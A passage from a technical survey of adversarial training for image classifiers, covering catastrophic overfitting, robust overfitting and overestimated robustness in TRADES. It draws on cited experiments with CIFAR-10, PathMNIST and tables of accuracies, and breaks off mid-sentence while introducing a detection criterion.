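During training with a one-step attack, a network can do well for many epochs and then lose almost all of its robustness within a single epoch. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Afterwards, the network still resists the one-step attack used in training, but PGD at the same radius fools it on nearly every image. Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting, which is a gradual decline in robustness late in training, and from collapse, in which the network also loses its clean accuracy.

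### What the accuracy curves look like

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 using plain FGSM, with no random start (*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, 2020). For about the first 22 epochs, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than under FGSM. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who measured only accuracy under FGSM would think the network had become far more robust.

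Accuracy under FGSM can even exceed clean accuracy. *SORA* reports results for a PreActResNet-18 (a ResNet-18 with its layers in a different order) trained with plain FGSM on TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 images in 200 classes. The network correctly classified 36.61% of unaltered images and 88.21% of images under FGSM, so the attack corrected the prediction on about half of the images. Under ten-step PGD (PGD-10), accuracy was 0.01%.

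A large gap between accuracy under the training attack and accuracy under a longer PGD attack is a more dependable sign of the failure than a change in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy usually rises when the failure happens. *SORA* describes the failure as leaving clean accuracy intact, but in its own results on PathMNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of bowel tissue, plain FGSM training ended with 36.54% clean accuracy, compared with 83.49% for two-step PGD training.

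### How one full step misses the worst image

Suppose an attack can move an image in only one direction, by up to 8 levels out of 255, and that the loss after a move of $\delta$ is

$$L(\delta) = 1 + 0.4\,\delta - 0.05\,\delta^2$$

The slope at the unaltered image is 0.4. FGSM moves the full distance in the uphill direction, which would raise the loss to 4.2 if the slope stayed the same. But the slope is $0.4 - 0.1\,\delta$, so it falls to zero at $\delta = 4$ and is negative beyond that.

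| δ | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

FGSM ends at $\delta = 8$, where the loss is 1.0, the same as on the unaltered image. PGD with steps of 2 recomputes the slope after each step, so it reaches the maximum loss of 1.8 at $\delta = 4$ and stays there.

If the loss is locally linear, meaning that its gradient is the same throughout the permitted set, FGSM finds the exact maximum. It also does so for a mildly curved loss, as long as no component of the gradient changes sign within that set. In the example the curvature is too strong, so the weight update uses an image that is no harder than the original. The update does not address the dangerous image at $\delta = 4$ or keep the loss from becoming more curved.

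With slightly more curvature, the attack lowers the loss. Replacing 0.05 with 0.06 gives a loss of 0.36 at $\delta = 8$, well below the clean value. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls images whose loss falls under attack "abnormal adversarial examples." It reports that a few appear before catastrophic overfitting and proposes a penalty (AAER) that discourages them. However, *SORA* tracked their share of each batch during an FGSM run and found that it rose only after FGSM and PGD accuracy had diverged. The first few may be a symptom of the coming failure but too rare to serve as a warning.

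Failed networks do show this kind of bend. *SORA* tested a network that had failed in training at 8/255 against FGSM steps of other lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply for a step of 2/255 but was high for a step of 6/255. The network had become robust near the point where the training attack lands, but vulnerable between the clean image and that point.

### Why a random start helps, up to a point

The table covers the one-step runs by Wong and colleagues from the previous section. The "typical change" is the root mean square change to a pixel value, in levels out of 255. It is calculated from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's formula, $\varepsilon^2/3 + \alpha^2/2 - \alpha^3/(6\varepsilon)$, for the average squared change after a random start and a step of length $\alpha$.

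| Start | Step | Typical change | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 8.0 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Random | 8/255 | 6.5 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10/255 | 7.1 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16/255 | 8.0 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

A random start shortens the perturbation because many values start on the opposite side of zero from the direction they move. A value that starts at −5 and moves up by 8 ends at 3, well inside the limit of 8. With a step of 16, every value reaches the limit wherever it starts, so the perturbation is as large as with a zero start. Both runs in which values typically changed by 8 failed.

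Wong and colleagues suggested instead that training examples need to cover the whole permitted set of perturbations. A one-step attack that starts from zero changes each value by the full radius or not at all, so the network never trains on anything in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running ten-step PGD training with every value of the final perturbation pushed out to +8 or −8. If the explanation were right, robust accuracy should have fallen, but it was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

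They then tested their explanation that a shorter perturbation keeps FGSM closer to the region where its linear approximation holds. Plain FGSM with a zero start and a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start and a step of 10/255. Plain FGSM with the full step reached 36.35%. All three runs used early stopping, so the last figure comes from before the failure. The similarity of the first two results is good evidence that the random start works mainly by making the perturbation smaller.

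With a smaller perturbation, training still fails, but at a larger radius. In the same study, the random start raised the largest radius at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. Early stopping can save some robustness by ending training as soon as PGD accuracy drops on a small batch of training images. With this method, Wong and colleagues recovered 38.86% robust accuracy from the zero-start run in the table and 40.38% from the run with a step of 16/255. But clean accuracy was only about 71% in both, probably in part because the runs ended before the learning rate had decreased.

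### Gradient alignment and GradAlign

To measure how far a network is from local linearity, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ in the permitted set:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)\right]$$

They call this gradient alignment. It equals 1 for a locally linear loss and is near 0 when the gradients at the two points are almost perpendicular. In the one-dimensional example, the slope is positive on three quarters of the range from −8 to 8 and negative on the rest, so the alignment is 0.5. In their FGSM run, alignment dropped sharply at the same time as PGD accuracy.

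Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the failure in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, where even one filter could make the loss highly non-linear around an image. This rules out explanations that rely on depth or an excess of parameters.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes low gradient alignment. If a drop in alignment causes the failure, preventing it should keep FGSM training robust. In their CIFAR-10 experiments it did, even at large radii, with results close to those of ten-step PGD training. According to *SORA*, GradAlign needs an additional forward pass and about three times the memory of plain FGSM training.

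GradAlign does not prevent the loss of robustness on every dataset. In later tests, *SORA* measured 42.49% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a PreActResNet-18 trained with GradAlign on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.00% for plain FGSM training. On PathMNIST, GradAlign gave only 0.77%. These runs used settings from earlier work, and a different penalty weight might have done better. However, *SORA* also searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets.

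One possible reason is that GradAlign checks the gradient at random points, while the loss may bend more in the attack's direction. *SORA* therefore measures alignment between the gradient at the start of the attack and the gradient at the adversarial example. Training already computes almost everything needed for this, because the backward pass for the weight update only has to continue one layer further, to the pixels. In one FGSM run, this measure began to fall around batch 3,775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated around batch 3,825. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's alignment measure fell at about the same time, but it requires additional passes.

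The training method in *SORA* uses the change in slope to choose a step size. In the example above, a trial step of 8 changes the slope from 0.4 to −0.4, so the ratio of the new slope to the old is −1. Dividing the trial step by one minus this ratio gives $8/2 = 4$, the location of the maximum. For a real network, the method averages the ratio over pixels and recent batches, replaces the trial step in the formula with a constant, and caps the result at $2\varepsilon$. It then gives each pixel value a random step between zero and that size.

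On CIFAR-10, the chosen step stayed at the cap for almost all of training, so the rule had little effect. It mattered more on PathMNIST, where removing it lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. The table lists results for PreActResNet-18 from *SORA*, in percent. N-FGSM is a version of FGSM training that uses larger random starts and does not clip the perturbation to the radius.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack |
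|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.80 | 0.00 | 36.54 | 0.42 |
| FGSM, random start | 82.61 | 42.48 | 60.34 | 1.03 |
| GradAlign | 82.40 | 42.49 | 45.71 | 0.77 |
| N-FGSM | 79.05 | 43.95 | 74.86 | 1.90 |
| SORA | 79.90 | 43.83 | 84.88 | 35.54 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.78 | 42.30 | 83.49 | 40.84 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.37 | 46.15 | 77.62 | 50.70 |

The simplest remedy in the table is to add a second attack step. Two-step PGD kept its robustness on every combination of dataset and network for which *SORA* lists it, but it requires one more forward and backward pass per update. On PathMNIST, it was also 5.3 points more robust than SORA. The elaborate one-step methods are worth considering mainly when the extra pass would take too much compute.

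### A pattern that gives away the label

Curvature explains how the attack misses the worst image, but not why the altered images become easier to classify than the originals. The attack uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. A network can learn to use this information to lower its training loss without becoming resistant to any other attack.

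In 2023, He and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind, which they called self-fitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as a process in which the network puts information into the perturbation and learns to detect it through a separate internal pathway. A related idea is that the network comes to depend on discriminative non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well but change under a small perturbation.

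Zhao and colleagues compare the failure to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a fixed pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network later assigns any image with the trigger to a chosen class. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to act as weak triggers for the correct class. If so, the perturbations for images of one class should have something in common, and removing what they share should prevent the failure.

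They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at radius 16/255, twice the usual value. For each class, they kept a running average of the gradient signs that FGSM uses, and added a loss term that pushes each image's signs away from its class average. FGSM training with a random start ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-10 without the term and 33.99% with it. The term also prevented the failure on CIFAR-100, with a second network, and with a different one-step method.

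This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, a term that acts on the gradient signs may change the loss surface in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the trigger's effect. Another of their measurements fits the account less well, because a trigger for each class should make the classes easier to tell apart. The gradient signs for different classes had clearly different distributions in the healthy network, but the distance between those distributions fell to zero in the failed network. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the shared pattern is only a small part of the perturbation and call the failure a weak-trigger case.

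They also tried remedies for backdoors. One epoch of training on unaltered images restored a failed network's robustness, but the failure tended to return when one-step training resumed. Failed networks had a few weights much larger than the average in their layer. A steep penalty on such outliers in the convolutional layers was a more lasting remedy and kept all three test runs stable, with a final accuracy of 36.21% under PGD-10. An ordinary penalty on the squares of all weights did not prevent the failure. GradAlign, run for comparison, ended at 0.00% in all three runs at this radius.

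The outlier penalty also helped with deliberately poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues added a faint pattern for each class to CIFAR-10 images, so that networks trained on them learned the patterns and not the objects. The penalty raised accuracy on unaltered images from 10.05% to 86.48% with patterns of up to 6/255, but only from 9.85% to 46.57% with patterns of up to 8/255. A network plausibly needs some unusually large weights to react to a very faint pattern, whether the pattern comes from an attacker or from FGSM. This would explain why one penalty works for both, although it doesn't show that the two failures have the same cause.

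### Drift in the weights

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracks the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at radius 8/255. Pan saved the weights and their exponential moving average every 100 batches. Each new batch contributes 0.05% to this average, so it mostly reflects the last few thousand batches. The failure came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs.

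Most of the robustness disappeared between two neighbouring checkpoints. PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the direction of the training attack and the direction of a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two attacks no longer had anything in common. The averaged weights, in contrast, kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. (This holds only after recomputing the batch normalization statistics for the averaged weights. With the old statistics, the averaged network performed at chance level.)

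Saving checkpoints even more often showed that the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped, which is too fast to see in measurements taken once per epoch. Images with the smallest lead for the correct class tended to fail first, and about 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image.

After the failure, accuracy under PGD-3, an attack with three steps of 2/255, rose to 86% even though PGD-10 defeated the network. Pan calls this gradient masking and warns that such weak attacks do not reliably detect the failure. The masking also explains the rise in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, because once the training attack stops producing hard images, the procedure is close to standard training.

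To find out why training doesn't correct the problem, Pan measured the training loss and robust accuracy along straight lines from the averaged weights to the current weights. On the lines that ended in a failed network, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value, while the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so minimizing the loss does hardly anything to bring them back.

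The 7.5% may understate how much the training loss responds. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which in its usual form sets the target probability to 0.64 for the correct class and 0.04 for each of the other nine. The loss then can't go below about 1.44, while guessing uniformly gives 2.30. If the reported loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change covers roughly a sixth of the range between those values. The jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured also suggests that a failed network eventually does much better on its training objective. Moving in this direction may barely reduce the loss at the start of the failure but clearly reduce it later.

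The proposed remedy is to reset the weights to their average when robustness drops. After each epoch, Pan measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 images kept out of training. If this accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, training continues from the averaged weights. At least three epochs must pass between resets, and a run can have at most five.

The reset works only with a one-step method designed for it. This method adds penalties that keep the logits for an image and its adversarial example close together, and needs three forward passes per update. Without resets, two of four runs on CIFAR-10 failed, and mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 29.1%. With resets, all four runs stayed robust, and the mean was 50.45%. The reset also has to happen early enough. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 points delayed the reset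 by one epoch, by which time the average had also deteriorated, and final accuracy was 7.94%.

All four runs with resets enabled succeeded, but only one triggered any resets, so the successes are weaker evidence for the rescue than they appear. Pan acknowledges that zero failures in four runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. A separate control provides more direct evidence. A run known to fail reached 49.99% robust accuracy when it was reset at a fixed epoch, regardless of its robustness at that point.

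Pan also reports that the remedy fails for plain FGSM training, the method on which the study measured the drift. Resets gave 38.34%, no better than keeping the averaged weights, and a continuous pull towards the average gave 0.00%. Pan's explanation is that the drift under plain FGSM has a persistent direction, so the average eventually moves with it. But if so, something must be pushing the weights in that direction, and a flat training loss can't be the whole explanation. Overfitting to the attack's own pattern could be what pushes them, and the loss of local linearity would be its visible effect on the loss surface. The accounts would then describe different parts of one process, although no experiment described here tests them together.

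### Whether some architectures are safer

*SORA* trained several networks with the same one-step methods. The table shows the results, in percent, of FGSM training with a random start on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Results for the four convolutional networks are averages over three runs.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 82.61 | 53.32 | 47.16 |
| SENet-18 | 77.91 | 59.19 | 31.00 |
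| ResNet-18 | 78.90 | 66.18 | 15.95 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 84.12 | 92.10 | 0.06 |
| ViT-Small | 42.71 | 26.55 | 26.26 |

The averages for SENet-18 and ResNet-18 combine runs with very different results. Their standard deviations, about 22 points each, are what one would expect if one of three SENet-18 runs and two of three ResNet-18 runs had failed. The large WideResNet failed in every run. Networks from the same family can thus behave very differently under the same training recipe, and even the order of the layers seems to matter.

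ViT-Small is a small vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to each other through attention. It stayed robust on CIFAR-10 after plain FGSM training, with 25.41% accuracy under FGSM and 25.39% under PGD-10. A ResNet-18 had 85.99% and 0.06%. ViT-Small also stayed robust on CIFAR-100. The alignment between its successive attack gradients remained close to 1 during training, but could drop to around 0.7 for ResNets. *SORA* cites these results as support for earlier findings that vision transformers are less prone to catastrophic overfitting, but calls for further investigation.

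The same network failed on PathMNIST. After plain FGSM training, it scored 56.96% on unaltered images, 82.40% under FGSM and 8.15% under PGD-10. Vision transformers are therefore not immune, and their apparent advantage on CIFAR-10 may exist only because this one did not fit the training images well enough to reach the point of failure. Vision transformers usually need far more data than CIFAR-10 provides, and this one reached only 38.04% clean accuracy there with plain FGSM training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18 had about 40% accuracy under PGD when it failed, and the transformer never approached that level.

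Testing this would require one-step training of transformers on a large dataset. *SORA* does not include ImageNet training of transformers, for lack of computing resources. Singh and colleagues did train a ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet with one-step APGD, and it stayed robust under AutoAttack, so it had not suffered catastrophic overfitting. But they used a radius of 4/255, at which even plain FGSM training of a ResNet-18 works on CIFAR-10.

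## Slow starts, robust overfitting and misleading validation scores

Training with several attack steps usually prevents catastrophic overfitting, but other problems can still occur. Accuracy may hardly rise during the first epochs. Robust accuracy may peak and then fall on test images while it keeps rising on training images. The validation attack may also miss adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find, so the validation score overstates the network's robustness.

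### Why a large radius slows the start

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) studies how the attack radius changes the loss as a function of the weights. One example has a single weight $\theta$, a single input $x = 1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$. Without an attack, the loss falls as $\theta$ becomes more negative. An attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can move $x$ anywhere between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The loss is highest at $x = 1+\varepsilon$ when $\theta$ is positive and at $x = 1-\varepsilon$ when $\theta$ is negative, so the slope of the worst-case loss jumps at $\theta = 0$.

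| Radius | Slope just below θ = 0 | Slope just above θ = 0 | Best θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | as negative as possible |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | as negative as possible |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

To make progress, training has to push the weight $\theta$ below zero. At radius 0.6, the slope there is less than half its value without an attack, so the weight moves slowly. At radius 1.2, the slope has changed sign and the best weight is zero, which makes the model a constant classifier, with the same output for every input.

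Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers with three or more classes. Above a certain radius, setting all the weights to zero minimizes the worst-case loss. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, whose loss has a more complicated shape. But deep networks usually start with weights close to zero, and the experiments show a similar effect. During the first 2,000 batches of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a larger radius led to smaller gradients, less movement of the weights and a slower fall in training error. A network stuck near zero weights has a loss near 2.30, the value for uniform guessing.

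Some networks never get past the slow start. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every image is "dead", and adversarial training tends to favour dead units because a perturbation can't change their output. If every unit in a layer dies, the layers before it receive no gradient and the layers after it receive a constant input. The run has then collapsed, and more epochs won't help. Liu and colleagues report that this collapse usually happens in narrow networks trained with a large perturbation radius.

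### Large gradients and sharp minima at the end

The table also shows why training may not settle. At radius 1.2, the minimum is at a kink at zero, where the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1. The gradient doesn't shrink as the weight approaches zero, so an optimizer with a fixed step size keeps moving back and forth.

In a deep network, a kink appears wherever a tiny change in the weights makes a different perturbation the worst one. The many near-ties that Mądry and colleagues found suggest that this could happen often. For two sets of weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, Liu and colleagues derive the bound

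$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le a\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon b$$

where $L_\varepsilon$ is the worst-case loss, and $a$ and $b$ measure how quickly the ordinary loss gradient changes with the weights and with the image. The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights approach each other. The second doesn't, and it grows with the radius.

An upper bound permits such jumps but doesn't prove that they happen, so the experiments matter more. In the last 2,000 batches, gradients were almost zero in standard training and grew with the radius in adversarial training. The curvature of the loss around the final weights also grew with the radius, so the minima were sharper at larger radii. Liu and colleagues then moved the weights a short distance in opposite directions and compared the resulting perturbations. The perturbations stayed similar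 along random directions but differed greatly along the direction of greatest curvature, as the explanation predicts.

### Warming up the radius

The proposed remedy is to begin with a small radius and increase it. In the linear version, the radius at epoch $d$ of a warm-up lasting $D$ epochs is

$$\varepsilon(d) = (\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\frac{d}{D} + \varepsilon_{\min}$$

clipped between zero and the target. With a minimum of 0, a maximum of 8/255 and a ten-epoch warm-up, the radius is 4/255 at epoch 5. A cosine version changes more slowly at both ends. Neither adds any computation.

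The table gives accuracies in percent, converted from the error rates that Liu and colleagues report. Robust accuracy is measured under 100-step APGD with the cross-entropy loss.

| Dataset, network and radius | Clean, constant radius | Clean, linear warm-up | Robust, constant radius | Robust, linear warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, 0.4 | 98.44 | 98.94 | 84.82 | 86.09 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8/255 | 71.75 | 76.44 | 41.82 | 42.26 |
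| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 81.38 | 81.45 | 42.74 | 44.31 |

VGG, an older convolutional design, gained 4.7 points of clean accuracy, while ResNet-18 gained 1.6 points of robust accuracy. The other two networks' robust gains were smaller than the variation between runs. On MNIST, warm-up also made training succeed over a wider range of learning rates. Warming up the learning rate instead did not have the same benefit.

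The same study reports robust accuracy of about 50% for ResNet-18, but this comes from combining the predictions of three saved models. Combining three models trained without radius warm-up gave 49.7%, so warm-up added only about 0.6 points.

All figures in the table come from the last epoch, which was epoch 200 for the CIFAR-10 networks. Choosing an earlier checkpoint would probably have raised their robust accuracy by more than warm-up did.

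### Robust overfitting

In standard training, extra epochs rarely do much harm to test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training they can substantially lower robust test accuracy. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut and then declined to 48.6%, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

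Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so it did not reveal the robust overfitting. The table lists results under ℓ∞ attacks, in percent, again converted from error rates. The final robust accuracy is an average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset and radius | Best robust | Final robust | Clean at best checkpoint | Final clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
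| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. The ImageNet result is the largest but also the least clear, because it seems partly due to unstable training. When Rice and colleagues continued training a published model, its clean accuracy fell by 13.5 points, and its final robust accuracy varied between epochs with a standard deviation of almost 9 points. Long training on ImageNet doesn't always reduce robustness. The ConvNeXt-T of Singh and colleagues was more robust after 300 epochs than after 50, although they also selected their checkpoints.

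Rice and colleagues also found overfitting with several smoother learning-rate schedules, all of which reached a lower peak robust accuracy than the schedule with a sudden cut. Wider networks were more robust at both their best and final checkpoints, but a large gap between the two remained.

Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting require different checks. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting shows up only on new images, because the network does resist attacks on the images it trained on. Robust overfitting can also occur in one-step training. Rice and colleagues avoided catastrophic overfitting by shortening the FGSM step to 7/255, but robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%. A 50-epoch run whose learning rate rose and then fell ended at 46.8%, close to its best, because it stopped before the decline.

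### Why early stopping matched later methods

TRADES originally appeared much more robust than PGD training, with 56.6% accuracy compared with 47.0% on CIFAR-10 under the same 20-step attack. Rice and colleagues traced most of this difference to the choice of checkpoint. The public TRADES code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped after epoch 76, almost exactly when robust accuracy peaked, while the PGD-trained model had continued training well past its peak.

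TRADES's robust accuracy fell to 49.4% by the end of a 200-epoch schedule. The best checkpoint from PGD training, with the same architecture and attack as in the TRADES paper, reached 57.7%, slightly above the published TRADES figure. So the original comparison didn't show that the TRADES loss was better, because it compared TRADES near its peak with PGD training after it had overfitted.

This selection used the test images, so Rice and colleagues repeated it for a PreActResNet-18 with 1,000 training images set aside for validation. The checkpoint chosen on those images had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint, so early stopping doesn't depend on test results.

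They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting. Penalties on large weights, masking out part of each image (Cutout) and blending pairs of images (MixUp) all left final robust accuracy between 44.8% and 51.2%, lower than with early stopping. Only extra data combined with early stopping was clearly better than early stopping alone. With 500,000 additional images labelled by a standard classifier, the best checkpoint reached 59.8% robust accuracy, although accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch.

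### Memorised labels

Early stopping avoids the decline, which *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) attributes to the training labels. The usual label assigns probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to all others. A probability of 1 may be too high for an image close to the decision boundary, especially after an attack has moved it closer. Once the learning rate falls, the network can memorise such labels and become less robust on new images.

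Networks have enough capacity to do this. Dong and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images random labels, and a wide ResNet trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on its training images. PGD training failed to converge on the same labels, but it converged when it started with the loss on unaltered images and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked ones, which resembles warming up the radius.

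Two observations support the link to robust overfitting. First, Dong and colleagues saw no overfitting at small radii, where fewer altered images should end up near a boundary. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a slightly weaker pattern, with overfitting on CIFAR-10 less pronounced at 2/255 than at larger radii. Second, two networks trained from different random seeds largely agreed on which images were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so difficulty depends mostly on the image. But this agreement doesn't show that memorising the hard images causes the decline.

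Dong and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with an experiment on the labels. They kept a running average of the network's predictions for each training image and penalized predictions under attack that moved away from it. This method, temporal ensembling, stops the network from becoming fully confident about images it found hard earlier in training. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best checkpoints were those with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on the test set.

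| Training method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.74 | 41.84 |
| PGD, label smoothing | 49.02 | 44.39 |
| PGD, temporal ensembling | 50.59 | 49.62 |
| PGD, distillation and weight averaging | 50.42 | 49.83 |

Label smoothing, which lowers the target confidence by the same amount for every image, left most of the decline, whereas temporal ensembling, which adjusts the target for each image, removed most of it. This fits the view that the problem lies with particular images, though temporal ensembling may not isolate that effect, because its running average of predictions also makes training more stable in general.

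The last row combines weight averaging with distillation, which trains the network on another network's predicted probabilities. The result doesn't show how much each technique contributes.

### Flat minima and weight perturbation

Another explanation is that the loss surface is sharp around the final weights, meaning that a small change in the weights greatly raises the loss. Such a network may depend on details of the training set. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) measured sharpness while training a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The loss surface was flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103 and became sharper afterwards. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) found the same pattern with measures that don't depend on the scale of the weights.

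To test whether flatness helps, Wu and colleagues attack the weights as well as the images:

1. Create adversarial images with ten-step PGD.
2. Move the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss on these images, by at most a small fraction of each layer's size, such as 0.5%.
3. Compute the weight gradient at this worse position.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the update there.

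Training then favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The method adds about 8% to training time. With a limit of 1%, final robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 44.44% to 54.73% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.82% to 30.28% on CIFAR-100. The best checkpoint on CIFAR-100 also improved, from 27.22% to 30.71%, a gain that early stopping alone would not have given.

A flat loss surface isn't enough for high robust accuracy. The early-stopped network had the flattest surface of the methods compared, but not the highest robust accuracy, because it had learned less from its training images. Strengthening the weight perturbation to 2% also flattened the surface but lowered test robustness. The explanations based on labels and on flatness may be compatible, because fitting a few hard images with full confidence could well require a sharp minimum.

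Researchers still disagree about the cause of robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to the training objective, in which the attack and the weight update use the same smooth loss as a stand-in for classification error. It proposes an attack that instead maximizes the margin by which a wrong class outscores the correct one, and reports that this eliminates robust overfitting.

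The decline has become easier to prevent. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) tested a method that interpolates between sets of weights during training, and reports a minimal gap between the best and final checkpoints of a ResNet-18 on three datasets. The method beat its best competitor under AutoAttack by 0.40 to 2.17 points, so removing the decline did not bring a large gain in robustness. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies.

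### TRADES runs that only look robust

Early stopping can pick the wrong checkpoint if training has made the validation attack's results misleading. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues found this problem in TRADES runs that differed only in their random seed. The table compares two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with $\beta = 3$. All values are percentages.

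| Test | Ordinary run | Overestimated run |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.63 | 55.93 |
| PGD-10 | 24.41 | 28.72 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 23.93 | 19.24 |
| Square Attack | 24.26 | 12.15 |
| AutoAttack | 20.27 | 10.42 |

Someone who looked only at clean accuracy and PGD-10 would choose the second network, although it is about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack succeeds where PGD fails, a clear sign of gradient masking.

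Li and colleagues measured how often this happens by counting runs in which PGD-10 accuracy was at least 8 points higher than accuracy under Square Attack. The table shows how many of ten runs on CIFAR-100, with a learning rate of 0.1, met this criterion.

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate also helped. With $\beta = 3$ and a batch size of 128, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the count from ten to zero. The learning rate stayed constant during these runs. When it was cut during training, all three runs with $\beta = 1$ still failed, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack, but none of the three with $\beta = 3$ failed.

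CIFAR-10 was much less affected, with one failure in six runs at $\beta = 1$ and none at 3 or 6. The main TRADES result of Zhang and colleagues used $\beta = 6$ on CIFAR-10, so these findings give little reason to doubt it. Still, if one run in ten failed, a set of six runs would often contain no failures.

The TRADES attack seems to be the cause, because it increases the same difference between predictions that the weight update then reduces. The network can reduce this difference by becoming robust or by making the gradient useless to the attack. In the failed runs, training accuracy under attack sometimes exceeded clean training accuracy, much as in catastrophic overfitting, even though the attack took ten steps. When Li and colleagues replaced the TRADES attack with an ordinary PGD attack on the label, the overestimation disappeared, but clean accuracy fell to about 50%.

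### Detecting the problem, and runs that recover

Running Square Attack after every epoch would take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues instead use the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which needs only the gradient $g$ at the end of the validation attack:

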